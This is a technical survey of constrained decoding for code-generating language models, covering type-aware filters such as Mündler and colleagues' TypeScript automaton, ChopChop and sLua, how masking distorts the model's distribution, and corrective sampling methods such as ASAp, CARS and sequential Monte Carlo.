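About 94% of the compile errors that Mündler and colleagues found came from the type checker, so a syntax filter could help only a little. They estimated that even if it repaired every program with a syntax error, compile errors would fall by 9% on average on one set of programming tasks and by 5% on another.

Mündler and colleagues' filter is an automaton, a machine that reads text one character at a time and moves from state to state. A standard finite automaton has a fixed set of states, too few to record every name a program might declare, so theirs creates states as the text grows. Each state records the variables in scope and their types, the unfinished construct and the type it must end up with, and the return type of the surrounding function. If the text has several possible readings, the automaton is in several states at once.

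The construction ensures that from every state the automaton can reach, some continuation leads to a finished, well-typed program. Mündler and colleagues call this the prefix property. It makes the check itself very simple. If I is the set of starting states and γ(I, s) is the set of states after reading the text s, the filter accepts s exactly when

γ(I, s) ≠ ∅.

The filter accepts the text as long as at least one state of the automaton survives. An ordinary automaton may still have states left after the text has become impossible to complete, so checking for an empty set of states would catch the problem too late.

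To get the prefix property for a whole language, Mündler and colleagues start with small automata that each read one fixed word and join them as alternatives, sequences or repetitions. These joins preserve the property as long as the second part of any sequence has at least one valid text. Otherwise, no text that begins with the first part could be completed. Many rules then need little extra work. The automaton for using a variable is a set of alternatives, one for each name in scope. The automaton for declaring a variable accepts any name not yet taken, and any partial name can still become valid because the generator can always add another letter. When a block closes, the filter removes the names declared inside it from its record of names in scope.

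Expressions that need a particular type are much harder to handle, because the automaton must not enter a state from which that type cannot be reached. The filter first lists the types that the expression could have if it ended without any further operation. If `x` is a number, `xy` is a string and the text so far is `x`, the list contains both number and string, because the name might be incomplete.

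Next, the filter searches for a sequence of operations that leads from one of these types to the required one. Adding to a number gives another number, reading a member of a value gives that member's type, and calling a function gives its return type. The search follows one sequence as far as it can before trying another, and it marks each type it visits to avoid loops. It can ignore the arguments of functions and operators because the program can always supply a suitable constant.

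Marking is not enough to make the search stop. A TypeScript value has a member called `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself. That function also has a `valueOf`, so the search could keep reaching more deeply nested function types forever. The filter therefore skips a type if it is nested more deeply than both the current and required types and its innermost type has already come up. This can make the search miss a valid route, but the filter stays sound because skipping a type never adds a false one.

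Here is how this works on a short program whose second line is unfinished:

```
let age: number = 41;
let label: string =
```

1. The declaration says that `label` is a string, so the automaton expects an expression that ends up as a string.
2. The network proposes `ag`. The only name in scope that begins with these letters is `age`, which is a number, so the filter looks for a route from number to string. Multiplication leads back to number. The member `valueOf` leads to a function that returns a number, which is more deeply nested and contains nothing new, so the search skips it. The member `toString` leads to a function that returns a string. This is just as deeply nested, but string is a new type, so the search continues, and calling the function produces a string. The filter accepts `ag`.
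3. The network adds `e` and then proposes a semicolon. This would end the expression while it is still a number. No state survives, so the filter rejects the semicolon.
4. The network proposes `.to`. A number has a member that begins this way and leads to a string, so the filter accepts it. After `String()` the expression is a string and a semicolon may follow.

### What the type filter achieved

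Mündler and colleagues tested the filter on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks with tests. The models had to write a function from a description, translate one from Python, or repair one that did not compile. The table gives the results for writing from a description. Compile errors are totals for both collections, out of 1,020 programs per model, and "solved" is the percentage of programs that passed the tests. In each cell, the first number is without the filter and the second is with it.

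| Model | Compile errors | HumanEval solved | MBPP solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 170 → 71 | 29.1 → 30.2 | 40.4 → 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 → 23 | 56.6 → 58.3 | 65.4 → 67.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35 → 9 | 69.5 → 71.2 | 70.6 → 72.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 58 → 24 | 68.9 → 71.1 | 65.4 → 67.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 166 → 69 | 41.0 → 43.4 | 42.2 → 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36 → 15 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 76.3 → 76.6 |

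In total, compile errors fell from 540 to 211. In the repair task, the number of programs that still did not compile fell by 54% on average.

Functional correctness improved much less. The share of solved tasks rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points for new programs, 3.2 for translations and 7.6 for repairs. Mündler and colleagues give these as relative gains of 3.5%, 5.0% and 37.0%. The last is so large because the unfiltered models repaired few programs. The filter could do little for new programs, since only 8.8% of them failed to compile without it.

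How often the programs that compile because of the filter also pass their tests depends on the model. For Gemma 2 27B, 17 of 26 such programs passed, and for Qwen2.5 32B, 15 of 21 did. Based on the scores in the table, only about 15 of 99 passed for Gemma 2 2B. This may be because a strong model's type errors are mostly slips in otherwise sound solutions, while a weak model's programs often take the wrong approach as well.

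The filter built by Mündler and colleagues does not support all of TypeScript. To imitate one that does, they kept every program that compiled without the filter and regenerated only the failures with it on. But a program that does not compile cannot pass a test, so regenerating it could only raise the number of solved tasks or leave it unchanged. The comparison therefore could not have revealed any harm from blocking valid programs. A 2026 replication, discussed in a later section, found lower functional correctness.

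Two examples show what the filter does well. When translating from Python, Gemma 2 2B called `split()` with no argument, which Python allows but TypeScript does not. The filter rejected the closing bracket, and the model supplied a space as the separator. DeepSeek Coder 33B wrote a function that used a loop to look for a number's largest divisor but returned nothing if the loop found none. The filter blocked the function from ending there, and the model added `return 1`.

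The filter is also deliberately stricter than TypeScript in a few places. For example, it requires a type for every function parameter and return value, even where the compiler could infer one. Gemma 2 9B had written a loop over a list that looked correct, but the compiler inferred that an empty list could never hold anything, which also happens to human programmers. The problem went away once the filter required the model to write the type. Some incompleteness is therefore useful, though programmers who prefer to omit types may find the result wordy.

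Mündler and colleagues stopped generation after 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, and they traced the remaining errors to models that got stuck in a loop after a correction and never finished. For example, when the filter stopped CodeLlama 34B from calling `.sort` on a number, the model used `.toString` instead and then added one string operation after another until it reached the limit.

The filter raised the median time per program by 20% to 41% on HumanEval, depending on the model, and by an average of 52% on MBPP. The increase is this small because the filter checks only the tokens that the model draws, and on HumanEval the first draw passed 99.4% of the time even for Gemma 2 2B. When Mündler and colleagues computed a full mask at every step instead, no program finished within five minutes. The fast syntax engines of the previous section compute most of their masks in advance, which is far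 harder when the allowed tokens depend on what the program has declared.

### Other ways to enforce rules that depend on context

When a programmer types a dot after a variable in a code editor, a program called a language server lists the members that can follow. Monitor-Guided Decoding (Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) connects this kind of analysis to the generator and blocks members that do not exist. The approach takes little extra work to build because the language server already exists. However, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) point out in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that it concentrates on access to an object's members, and that it can accept a long token that begins correctly and ends wrongly, such as one that completes a real member name and then adds a misplaced bracket.

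#### A small language with a strong guarantee

Lingxiao Li and colleagues at Netflix wanted a language model to invent new abilities for video game characters while somebody is playing. No programmer sees the code before it runs, so it must not crash. They designed sLua, a simplified version of the scripting language Lua in which every local variable needs a declared type.

Their filter is a tree of small parsers. Each parser handles one construct, such as a text expression, with a short context-free grammar that has gaps for names. The filter fills these gaps with the names in scope when it creates the parser. If several constructs could come next, the tree has a branch for each, and the filter drops the branches that do not fit the text that follows. Declared types keep the tree small because they determine which type an expression must have before the expression begins.

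At each step the tree produces a pattern for the next piece of the program. If the pattern for a number were only "one or more digits", the model could add digits forever and the filter would have no signal to move on. So the pattern also includes the symbols that may end the number, such as a semicolon or a closing bracket, and the number ends when the model generates one. When a token extends past the end of a piece, the filter carries the extra characters over into the next pattern.

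Besides guaranteeing correct types, Li and colleagues prove that every script their system finishes will run to the end in the game without an error. The proof depends heavily on the language, which has no null pointers, no lists that can grow and no recursion, and which stops `while` loops after 100 iterations. The 55 functions that scripts can call never fail if their arguments have the right types. For example, a script cannot directly fetch the character at a given position, because there may be none. Instead, it passes code to `WithActorAt`, which runs the code only if it finds a character there. These restrictions suit short game scripts but would be too limiting for most other software.

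To test the system, the team had Qwen2.5-32B-Coder write 80 sets of abilities with the filter on. It failed only when a script ran past 1,500 tokens, and it succeeded more often than the same model or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did without the filter. But when Claude could correct its mistakes, it produced slightly more sets in the top quality band, 38 compared with 33 for Qwen with the filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored the sets for quality, which may have biased the scores toward its own work. The filter slowed generation from 18.9 to 7.6 tokens per second, not counting the time to update the parsers.

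One failure occurred because sLua has no comments, which the designers left out to keep parsing simple. When the model tried to start a comment with two slashes, the filter accepted the first as a division sign and rejected the second. The model then wrote meaningless arithmetic until it reached the limit.

#### Rules as functions on sets of programs

The TypeScript and sLua filters each contain one language's rules. Nagy and colleagues designed ChopChop so that users can supply their own rules by writing a grammar and one or more "pruners". ChopChop uses the grammar to compute the set of all syntax trees that could still result from the prefix. This set is usually infinite, so ChopChop stores it as a finite structure that refers to itself, as a grammar rule can. A pruner removes trees that break a rule from the set. If any trees remain, the filter accepts the prefix.

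A pruner for types closely resembles a type checker. If the required type is number and the variable `x` is a number, it keeps `x + 6` and rejects `false`. Function calls are harder to handle, because a function whose name is incomplete could take arguments of infinitely many types. The pruner waits until the name is complete before limiting the arguments to the right types. This delay loses little precision, since the name comes before the arguments, but it is one reason why the pruner accepts some prefixes that cannot be completed into a valid program. ChopChop therefore checks the finished program again before returning it.

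Nagy and colleagues compared their filter with that of Mündler and colleagues on 72 TypeScript tasks, using three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and five temperatures. These are the percentages of all 1,080 runs that gave a program that compiled:

| Filter | Compiled (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| ChopChop, syntax only | 60 |
| ChopChop, syntax and types | 86 |
| Mündler and colleagues | 96 |

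ChopChop's syntax filter did worse than no filter because its grammar covers only a small part of TypeScript and blocks many programs that would have compiled. Nagy and colleagues give the same reason for the older filter's lead, since that filter supports more of the language. The gap is widest at temperature 1, where models often don't follow the instruction to use only simple constructs. These figures don't measure whether the programs worked.

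ChopChop is also slower. CodeLlama 13B took 81 milliseconds per token without a filter, and the type check added 107 to 173 milliseconds, so generation took between two and three times as long. The filter of Mündler and colleagues added far less time in their own tests. Nagy and colleagues call an overhead like ChopChop's "a very small price to pay", which may be true for a short function.

In return, ChopChop lets users choose which rule to enforce. In a second experiment, models had to rewrite a formula, and the pruner enforced equivalence with the original. When the code was marked off from any commentary, the models succeeded in 26 of 150 runs without a filter, 39 with a syntax filter and 124 with the pruner. The syntax filter could let English prose through, because a row of words is a valid series of function calls in this small language. CodeLlama 7B could therefore begin with "Here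 is an equivalent refactored version" and stay within the grammar.

#### Grammars that grow with the program

A filter that only has to ensure that every name exists doesn't need type searches or sets of trees. In *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, Shuoming Zhang, Ruiyuan Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrite part of the grammar each time the program declares something. They call the result a decode-time grammar.

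One example is in TileLang, a specialised language for calculations on graphics processors. The program declares three blocks of memory, `A_shared`, `B_shared` and `C_local`, and then multiplies two matrices. An ordinary grammar accepts any identifier as the first operand, so the mask allowed 32,451 tokens there. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrote `ictensorA_dsp`, a name that appears nowhere else. With a decode-time grammar, the system adds each block to a record of the environment as soon as the model declares it. When the model reaches the operand, the system replaces "any identifier" with a list of the declared blocks and compiles this piece of grammar into a mask, which rules out the invented name.

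Shuoming Zhang and colleagues prove that such grammars cannot all be prepared in advance. Any finite collection would contain a fixed set of name lists, and a program can declare a name that is on none of them. The filter would then have to either block that name or allow undeclared ones.

The record does not have to come from the program. For a database query it can hold the table and column names, for a library its functions, and for a command-line tool the options the tool lists. Large models benefit too, since their mistakes often come from mixing in a similar language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeatedly wrote `T.Buffer`, from a related dialect, where TileLang uses `T.Tensor`. In tests on TileLang, SQL and P4, a language for network equipment, with models from 0.6 to 236 billion parameters, the method ruled out every reference to something that did not exist. The share of SQL queries that returned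 the right result rose from 76% to 100%. Throughput was 10.6% to 17.8% lower than with XGrammar.

This guarantees less than type safety does. The grammar can restrict an operand to names of the right kind, such as memory blocks, but the model still chooses among those names and can multiply the wrong two matrices.

Some rules apply to the whole program, for example that its steps must not form a cycle. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (Chen, Babikian and Hernández López, 2026) presents MeMoDecode, a system that checks such rules for domain-specific languages, which are small languages for one kind of task. It combines a syntax filter with a constraint solver. Each time the model completes a meaningful unit, the system translates it into facts about objects and their connections, and the solver checks whether the facts so far could still belong to a valid program.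 If not, the generator goes back to the last good point and tries again. Across four languages and six models, MeMoDecode raised the share of consistent programs by 23% on average compared with no filter and by 8% compared with a syntax filter alone.

The six systems ask for quite different kinds of work from the person who sets them up:

| System | Guarantee for finished output | What the author supplies |
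|---|---|---|
| Monitor-Guided Decoding | Members of objects exist, apart from errors inside long tokens | A connection to a language server |
| Type filter of Mündler and colleagues | Well-typed programs in part of TypeScript | An automaton and type search for each language |
| Parser tree for sLua | Well-typed scripts that also run without errors in the game | A restricted language, its small grammars and safe library functions |
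| ChopChop | Programs that pass the user's final check | A grammar, pruners and the check |
| Decode-time grammars | References only to things that exist | Sources of valid names and a small set of example programs |
| MeMoDecode | Correct syntax, and no step that the solver has ruled out | A grammar, a formal description of valid structures and a translation between them |

### What these filters leave out

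The type filter of Mündler and colleagues handles much everyday TypeScript, including loops, arrays, anonymous functions, sets and maps, optional parameters and error handling. It does not support user-defined classes or types, enumerations, loops over the keys of an object, functions that declare their own type parameters, or calls to functions that are defined later in the program. The only library it recognises is one for cryptography. This is often enough for short exercises, but most files in a real project begin with imports and rely on types that the project defines, so the filter would stop the model almost at once.

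Closing some of these gaps looks like ordinary programming work. To support imports, the filter would need the type of everything a library offers, and many TypeScript libraries already publish these types in a form a compiler can read. For a class defined in the program, the filter could add each member to the map of types as the model writes it. Functions with type parameters are harder to support because they multiply the routes the type search has to consider.

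ChopChop's TypeScript grammar is even smaller. Nagy and colleagues found that only 72 of 809 benchmark tasks could be solved in it, so their comparison used few tasks. None of the six systems was built to enforce Rust's ownership rules.

Supporting a new language takes considerable work. The TypeScript filter consists of 11,249 lines of Python, and its developers wrote around 400 tests and repeatedly compared its behaviour with that of the official compiler. The compiler has more than 427,000 lines, but it also covers much more. The developers expect many parts of the filter to carry over to other languages, because the core of their method deals with variables, functions and operators, which most typed languages share. They also suggest that designers of future languages could build their compilers from the start to check unfinished programs. Until then, each change to a language means updating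 both its compiler and its filter.

A filter works only with access to the model's probabilities for the next token. In 2025, as Mündler and colleagues note, commercial providers returned only the tokens the model had chosen, so customers could not add their own filters. The providers would have to run the filter on their servers, as some already did for JSON schemas.

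## How filtering changes which programs a model writes

A filter guarantees that programs obey a rule, but it also changes which valid programs the model tends to write. An ideal filter would remove the invalid programs and preserve the relative probabilities of the valid ones, so a program that was three times as likely as another would remain three times as likely. Masking preserves the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but not those of whole programs.

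### Where the distortion comes from

Suppose a model is calling a function from a library it has learned only imperfectly. It begins the name with `parse` (probability 0.9) or `load` (0.1). The library has functions that start with each, so a filter that checks names allows both tokens. After `parse`, the model puts only 1% of its probability on functions that exist. After `load`, it puts 90% on functions that exist.

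The mask changes nothing at the first step, so the model writes `parse` 90% of the time. At the next step the mask removes the invented names and scales up whatever remains, however little that is. It multiplies the surviving probabilities by 100 after `parse` but only by 1.11 after `load`. Removing the invalid programs and nothing else would give a very different result:

| First token | Probability of a valid call, no filter | Share with masking | Share if only invalid calls go |
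|---|---|---|---|
| `parse` | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 90% | 0.009 / 0.099 ≈ 9% |
| `load` | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090 | 10% | 0.090 / 0.099 ≈ 91% |

In general, let p(x) be the model's probability for a valid program x, and let Lᵢ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i. Masking divides by Lᵢ at every step, so

masked(x) = p(x) / (L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ), whereas restricted(x) = p(x) / Z.

Z is the total probability of all valid programs, 0.099 in the example. Z is the same for every program, so dividing by it preserves the proportions. But the product of the Lᵢ differs between programs, and is 0.01 for a `parse` call and 0.9 for a `load` call.

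A generator can follow the restricted distribution token by token if it knows one more quantity. Let c(s) be the probability that the model, continuing from the prefix s without a filter, would end up with a valid program. The right probability for token t is then

p(t | s) · c(st) / Σᵤ p(u | s) · c(su), where u runs over the vocabulary.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls c the "expected future grammaticality". A mask in effect sets c to 1 for every viable prefix, however unlikely a valid ending is. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking is exact at a given step only if c is the same for every allowed token.

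Park and co-authors demonstrated the problem with Mixtral 8x7B. When they asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. They then filtered its output with a grammar that accepts only `00000` and the five-digit binary strings beginning with 1, and just 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model often started with 0, which was fine without the grammar, but with the grammar the only string it could then produce was `00000`.

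Nie and colleagues measured the gap by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance was 0.996 when Qwen3-8B wrote strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep. This is an extreme case, since without a filter the model would have written a valid string about once in ten million attempts. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

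The same mechanism helps explain why filtered models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. The game-script filter accepted the first slash of a comment as a division sign. A valid ending was still possible after that slash but very unlikely, so c was close to zero and the restricted distribution would almost never have included the slash. Li and colleagues note that such loops are more common in smaller models and also occur with JSON, where a filter can let a model produce whitespace forever. They add that penalising repetition treats only the symptom.

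Calculating c exactly is infeasible for most rules, because it means adding up the network's probabilities over every possible continuation. Nie and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, even for a model that ignores context. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a hard puzzle. They also tried a quick estimate that looks one token ahead. In one test on bracket strings, it reduced the distance from 0.418 to 0.359, while an exact calculation, feasible for such a simple language, reduced it to 0.014. On some JSON formats, the estimate made the results worse.

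Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. This procedure leaves the large model's distribution unchanged. Nie and colleagues show that, when combined with a mask, it reproduces the masked distribution, including the distortion the mask introduces.

### Rejection sampling as the exact reference

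A simple way to get the restricted distribution exactly is to have the model write a whole program without a filter, test it with a checker, and start again if it is invalid. Discarding the invalid programs does not change the proportions between the valid ones. The method also needs no access to token probabilities, so customers of commercial models can use it.

The drawback is that this can take many attempts. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the average number of attempts per valid program is 1/Z. In the example this is 1/0.099, or about ten. For ordinary code it is often close to one, since over 90% of the new TypeScript programs in the tests by Mündler and colleagues compiled without any filter. For unusual formats it can be impractically high. In *Constrained Sampling for Language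 Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test scripts for the database engine SQLite, and only 2 of 500 satisfied the required grammar. At that rate, 100 valid scripts would take about 25,000 attempts.

### Learning from earlier programs

Park and co-authors proposed the first correction that provably approaches the restricted distribution, an algorithm called ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures). It keeps an estimate of c for every prefix it has visited and improves the estimates with each program:

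1. At the start, the estimate is 1 for every viable prefix and 0 for every dead one, so the first program comes from ordinary masking.
2. After each program, the algorithm works back from the last token to the first. At each prefix it replaces the estimate with the sum, over all next tokens, of the token's probability times the estimate for the longer prefix. Forbidden tokens contribute nothing.
3. The next program uses the formula for the restricted distribution, with the estimates in place of c.

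Suppose the first program in the example begins with `parse`. The allowed tokens after `parse` had a total probability of only 0.01, so the algorithm lowers its estimate for `parse` from 1 to 0.01. The weights for the next program are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for `parse` and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for `load`, so the probability of `parse` drops from 90% to about 8%. Once the algorithm has also generated a program that begins with `load`, the probability of `parse` settles at the correct value of 9%.

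The estimates never fall below the true values, and they converge to them as the number of programs grows. How fast they converge depends on how the invalid programs are distributed. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2025) explains that ASAp works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. If there are very many different errors, ASAp has to discover each one, and the paper likens its speed in that case to that of rejection sampling. The paper offers a method that tolerates some distortion in exchange for less computation.

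Park and co-authors had Mistral 7B write 2,000 programs with ASAp and 2,000 with masking for each of 36 small problems. ASAp came closer than masking to the restricted distribution on two of the three types of problem, but on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000 programs. The effect on correctness was mixed. On one string-processing problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363, because ASAp converged slowly and masking happened to favour the most likely answer.

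ASAp uses what it learns only for later programs. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes a method that also revises choices already made in the current program. On four datasets, its output was closer to the model's distribution than the output of masking or ASAp.

A more important successor, *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), removes the bias altogether. Its method, CARS, combines ASAp's record-keeping with rejection sampling, letting the model write without a mask and discarding invalid programs. After each attempt, valid or not, CARS uses the filter to find every forbidden token at each position, stores the prefixes ending in those tokens in a tree, and subtracts their probability from all future attempts. Only invalid programs lose probability, so the valid ones keep their proportions and every accepted program, including the first, follows the restricted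 distribution exactly.

Suppose the first attempt in the example produces an invented `parse` function. CARS then rules out 99% of the probability that follows `parse`. This leaves 0.009 for `parse` and 0.1 for `load`. Of that total, 0.099 is valid, so the next attempt succeeds with probability 0.099/0.109, or 91%. On average, CARS needs about two attempts to produce its first valid program, while rejection sampling needs ten.

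Parys and colleagues compared the methods on Spider with Llama 3.1 8B and a filter for SQL syntax:

| Method | Queries with the right result (%) | Programs generated per query |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5 | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6 | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8 | 1.11 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 56.7 | 10 |
| Markov chain | 56.9 | 10 |

The next two parts cover the last two methods. The methods other than masking differ by no more than the variation between trials. Masking is about five points worse, and CARS avoids this loss by generating 11% more programs.

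CARS also works with an imperfect filter. It can skip checking a prefix when the check is too slow or impossible and still be exact, as long as it never marks a viable prefix as dead and the finished program is checked. This could make CARS useful for type rules, which have no exact filters.

It struggles when each failure rules out very little. If a rule concerns the twentieth token, an attempt can fail only after the model has freely chosen 19 tokens, and the next attempt will probably choose different ones and then make the same mistake. No exact method produced 100 valid SQLite scripts within 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models that Parys and colleagues tested when the prompt included the grammar.

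### Weighing several programs at once

Sequential Monte Carlo writes many programs in parallel and shifts effort towards those that the mask has distorted least. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, introduced it as a way to steer language models, at a cost similar to beam search. In the version of Loula and colleagues, N unfinished programs start with equal weights and go through these steps repeatedly:

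1. Extend: each program receives one more token, drawn from the masked probabilities.
2. Reweight: the algorithm multiplies each program's weight by L, the total probability that the allowed tokens had before rescaling.
3. Resample: the algorithm draws N programs from the current ones in proportion to their weights, with repeats allowed, and makes the weights equal again. It usually does this only once the weights have become very uneven.

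The weights undo the division that causes the distortion. If ten programs make the call in the example, on average nine begin with `parse` and one with `load`. At the next step, each `parse` program's weight falls to 0.01 and the `load` program's to 0.9. The nine `parse` programs together then have 0.09 of the total weight of 0.99, which is the correct 9%.

With only ten programs, though, there is a 35% chance that none begins with `load`, and reweighting cannot add one. Averaged over all cases, the method still gives `parse` about 39% of the time with ten programs. It converges to the restricted distribution as N grows, but the N required rises exponentially with the KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the masked and restricted distributions.

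The weights can also include checks that are too slow for a mask. For SQL, Loula and colleagues checked whether each column belonged to the table the query took it from. For Python, they ran the unfinished program on a test case after each line and looked for errors. Their results on Spider with Llama 3.1 8B and ten programs separate these effects:

| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No filter | 53.1 |
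| Masking | 55.9 |
| Masking and weights | 59.7 |
| Masking, weights and column check | 61.8 |
| The same with resampling | 62.0 |

On this task, correcting the distortion improved results more than the syntax filter itself did. In a planning task, the correction made no significant difference. The Python task had no distortion to correct, because the model already wrote grammatical code without a syntax filter. The whole improvement there, from 21.3% to 40.7%, came from running the partial programs. Loula and colleagues conclude that the gains from the weights are modest compared with those from the other parts of their method.

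They describe the overhead as minimal, since resampling takes almost no computation and the slow checks rarely take more than about 30 milliseconds per token. But that overhead is measured against generating the same number of programs with masking. Generating ten programs takes roughly ten times the computation of generating one, even if a GPU can process them in parallel.

Some filters never calculate L, because they draw a token and check only that one. Loula and colleagues derive unbiased estimates of the weights for masks that take a lot of computation to evaluate in full, so the method does not strictly require checking the whole vocabulary.

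A better first guess reduces the number of programs needed. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) improve the mask in two stages, the first of which accounts for the length limit. They express the rule as a finite automaton and work backwards from the last permitted token to calculate which states can still reach a valid ending in the remaining tokens. The mask then forbids any token that leaves too little room to finish, so every output is complete. For JSON calls to outside tools, with four programs at a time, about 5% of outputs were invalid with ordinary masking and none were invalid with this mask.

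The second stage estimates c. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of text model, to imitate the language model. Its simplicity makes it possible to calculate exactly how likely it is to finish validly from each point, and the generator uses this as a guide. The guide does not have to be accurate, since the weights correct its errors. On Spider, the percentages of correct queries were these:

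| Programs in parallel | Ordinary mask | Length-aware mask | With estimate of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 |
| 8 | 67.2 | 69.0 | 69.1 |

With only one program, there are no others to reweight it against, so the imitating model's errors go uncorrected. The length-aware mask slowed generation by 10%, compared with 8% for an ordinary mask. Estimating c made generation three to ten times slower, depending on the size of the imitating model, which also took a few GPU hours to prepare. For this task, the length-aware mask therefore offers most of the benefit for much less computing time. It relies on a finite automaton, so using it for a programming language would require a fixed limit on nesting.

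### Rewriting a finished program

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a complete program and improve it in steps, with a standard technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The first program x comes from masking. At each step the algorithm cuts x at some position, keeps the part before the cut and has the model write a new ending with the filter on. This gives a candidate y, which replaces x with probability

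α = min{ 1, p(y) · q(x | y) / (p(x) · q(y | x)) },

where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the current program is x. The formula should really contain the restricted probabilities, but these are p(x)/Z and p(y)/Z, and the unknown Z cancels. Every program along the way is valid, and the distribution gets steadily closer to the restricted one as the number of steps grows.

The cut can fall anywhere with equal probability, more often where the model was uncertain, or always at the beginning. If it always falls at the beginning, the model rewrites the whole program, and α is the new program's weight divided by the current one's, where the weight is again the product of the Lᵢ. In the example, a move from `parse` to `load` always succeeds because 0.9/0.01 exceeds 1, while a move back succeeds with probability 0.01/0.9, or 1.1%.

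But the chain can only accept programs that masking proposes, and only one in ten of those begins with `load`. After ten steps the program still begins with `parse` 34% of the time, and the chain needs about 38 steps to bring that figure within one percentage point of the correct probability. Rejection sampling would produce an exact sample after ten attempts on average. The chain makes sense when valid programs are so rare that rejection sampling might find none.

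Fuzzing is one such use. A fuzzer looks for bugs by feeding a program thousands of variations on a few starting inputs, which have to be valid and varied. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 100 starting inputs with each method, then ran the fuzzer on SQLite for an hour. It reached 28.3% of the code's branches with inputs from masking, 29.9% with ASAp and 33.7% with the best ten-step chain. Chains of two steps gave little improvement over masking.

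The Markov chain that worked best for fuzzing cut programs where the model was uncertain, but rewriting from the beginning came closer to the restricted distribution. Closeness to that distribution is therefore only a rough guide to what a fuzzer needs. In later tests by Parys and colleagues on an XML parser, inputs from CARS reached about 7,985 lines of code, those from the Markov chain 7,965 and those from masking 7,115. CARS needed 440 attempts to produce 100 inputs, while a ten-step chain generates 1,000 programs to produce the same number.

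### When the distortion matters

Masking gives nearly the same distribution as restriction when nearly all of the model's programs are already valid. Both methods divide p(x) by a number no greater than 1, so each valid program keeps at least its original probability. The two distributions therefore overlap by at least Z, the probability that an unfiltered program is valid, and the total variation distance between them is at most 1 − Z. In the TypeScript tests, about 97% of Gemma 2 27B's programs were valid without a filter, so masking could misplace at most about 3% of the probability.

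The bound assumes a complete filter, one that allows every valid program. A filter that forbids some valid programs adds its own bias, which the next section examines. The bound also applies to each request separately. A model that nearly always writes valid code can have a Z close to zero for a request that involves an unfamiliar library or an in-house format. But a low Z does not always mean a large distortion. If a format requires an unusual first line and the model nearly always writes valid code after it, filtering raises the probability of every valid program by about the same factor, so their relative probabilities barely change.

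Developers can estimate Z from the filter's records by averaging the product of the Lᵢ over many masked programs (in the example, Z = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099). Products that vary widely for the same request are a direct sign of distortion. A small sample can miss rare programs with large products, so a low estimate may understate Z.

Distortion also matters when the user wants only one program. At temperature 0, a masked generator takes `parse` because it is the most likely first token, and then has to choose among functions to which the model gave very low probability. Beam search can help by keeping `load` as an alternative. In *TreeCoder*, Princis, Sharma and David (2026) class beam search with the methods that look for the single most probable program, unlike ASAp and sequential Monte Carlo, which try to reproduce the distribution. They find that no method is best for every task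 and computing budget.

Raising Z may take less computation than correcting for a low Z. The obvious first step is to describe the required format in the prompt. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) proposes that the model first write a draft without the filter, then generate the final output with the filter on and the draft in its context. This improved accuracy over ordinary masking for models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The model settles the content in the draft, before the mask can interfere with it, but the final output need not follow the model's original distribution restricted to valid outputs.

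None of these corrections can add information missing from the model. They restore the relative probabilities it assigns to valid programs, which helps only if those probabilities favour good programs. In the example, the restricted distribution favours `load` because the model has learned more real functions that begin that way, but the task may still require one of the `parse` functions.

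## What happens when the filter forbids valid programs

The corrections in the previous section restore the model's preferences among the programs a filter allows, but they cannot bring back a valid program that the filter forbids. Most filters for full programming languages forbid some valid programs, and in June 2026 Biagiola and colleagues measured the harm this does.

### Three sets of programs

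Their analysis uses three sets. M contains the programs that the model tends to write, meaning those whose probability exceeds some small threshold for at least one request. T contains the programs that the target language allows, and C contains those that the filter allows. Ideally, C and T are the same. Where they differ, the effect depends on the model's habits:

| Kind of program | In M | In T | In C | Effect |
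|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely, invalid, forbidden | yes | no | no | The filter removes an error, which is its whole purpose |
| Likely, invalid, allowed | yes | no | yes | The error gets through |
| Likely, valid, forbidden | yes | yes | no | The model has to abandon a good program partway |
| Unlikely, valid, allowed | no | yes | yes | The model may end up here after the filter blocks its first choice |

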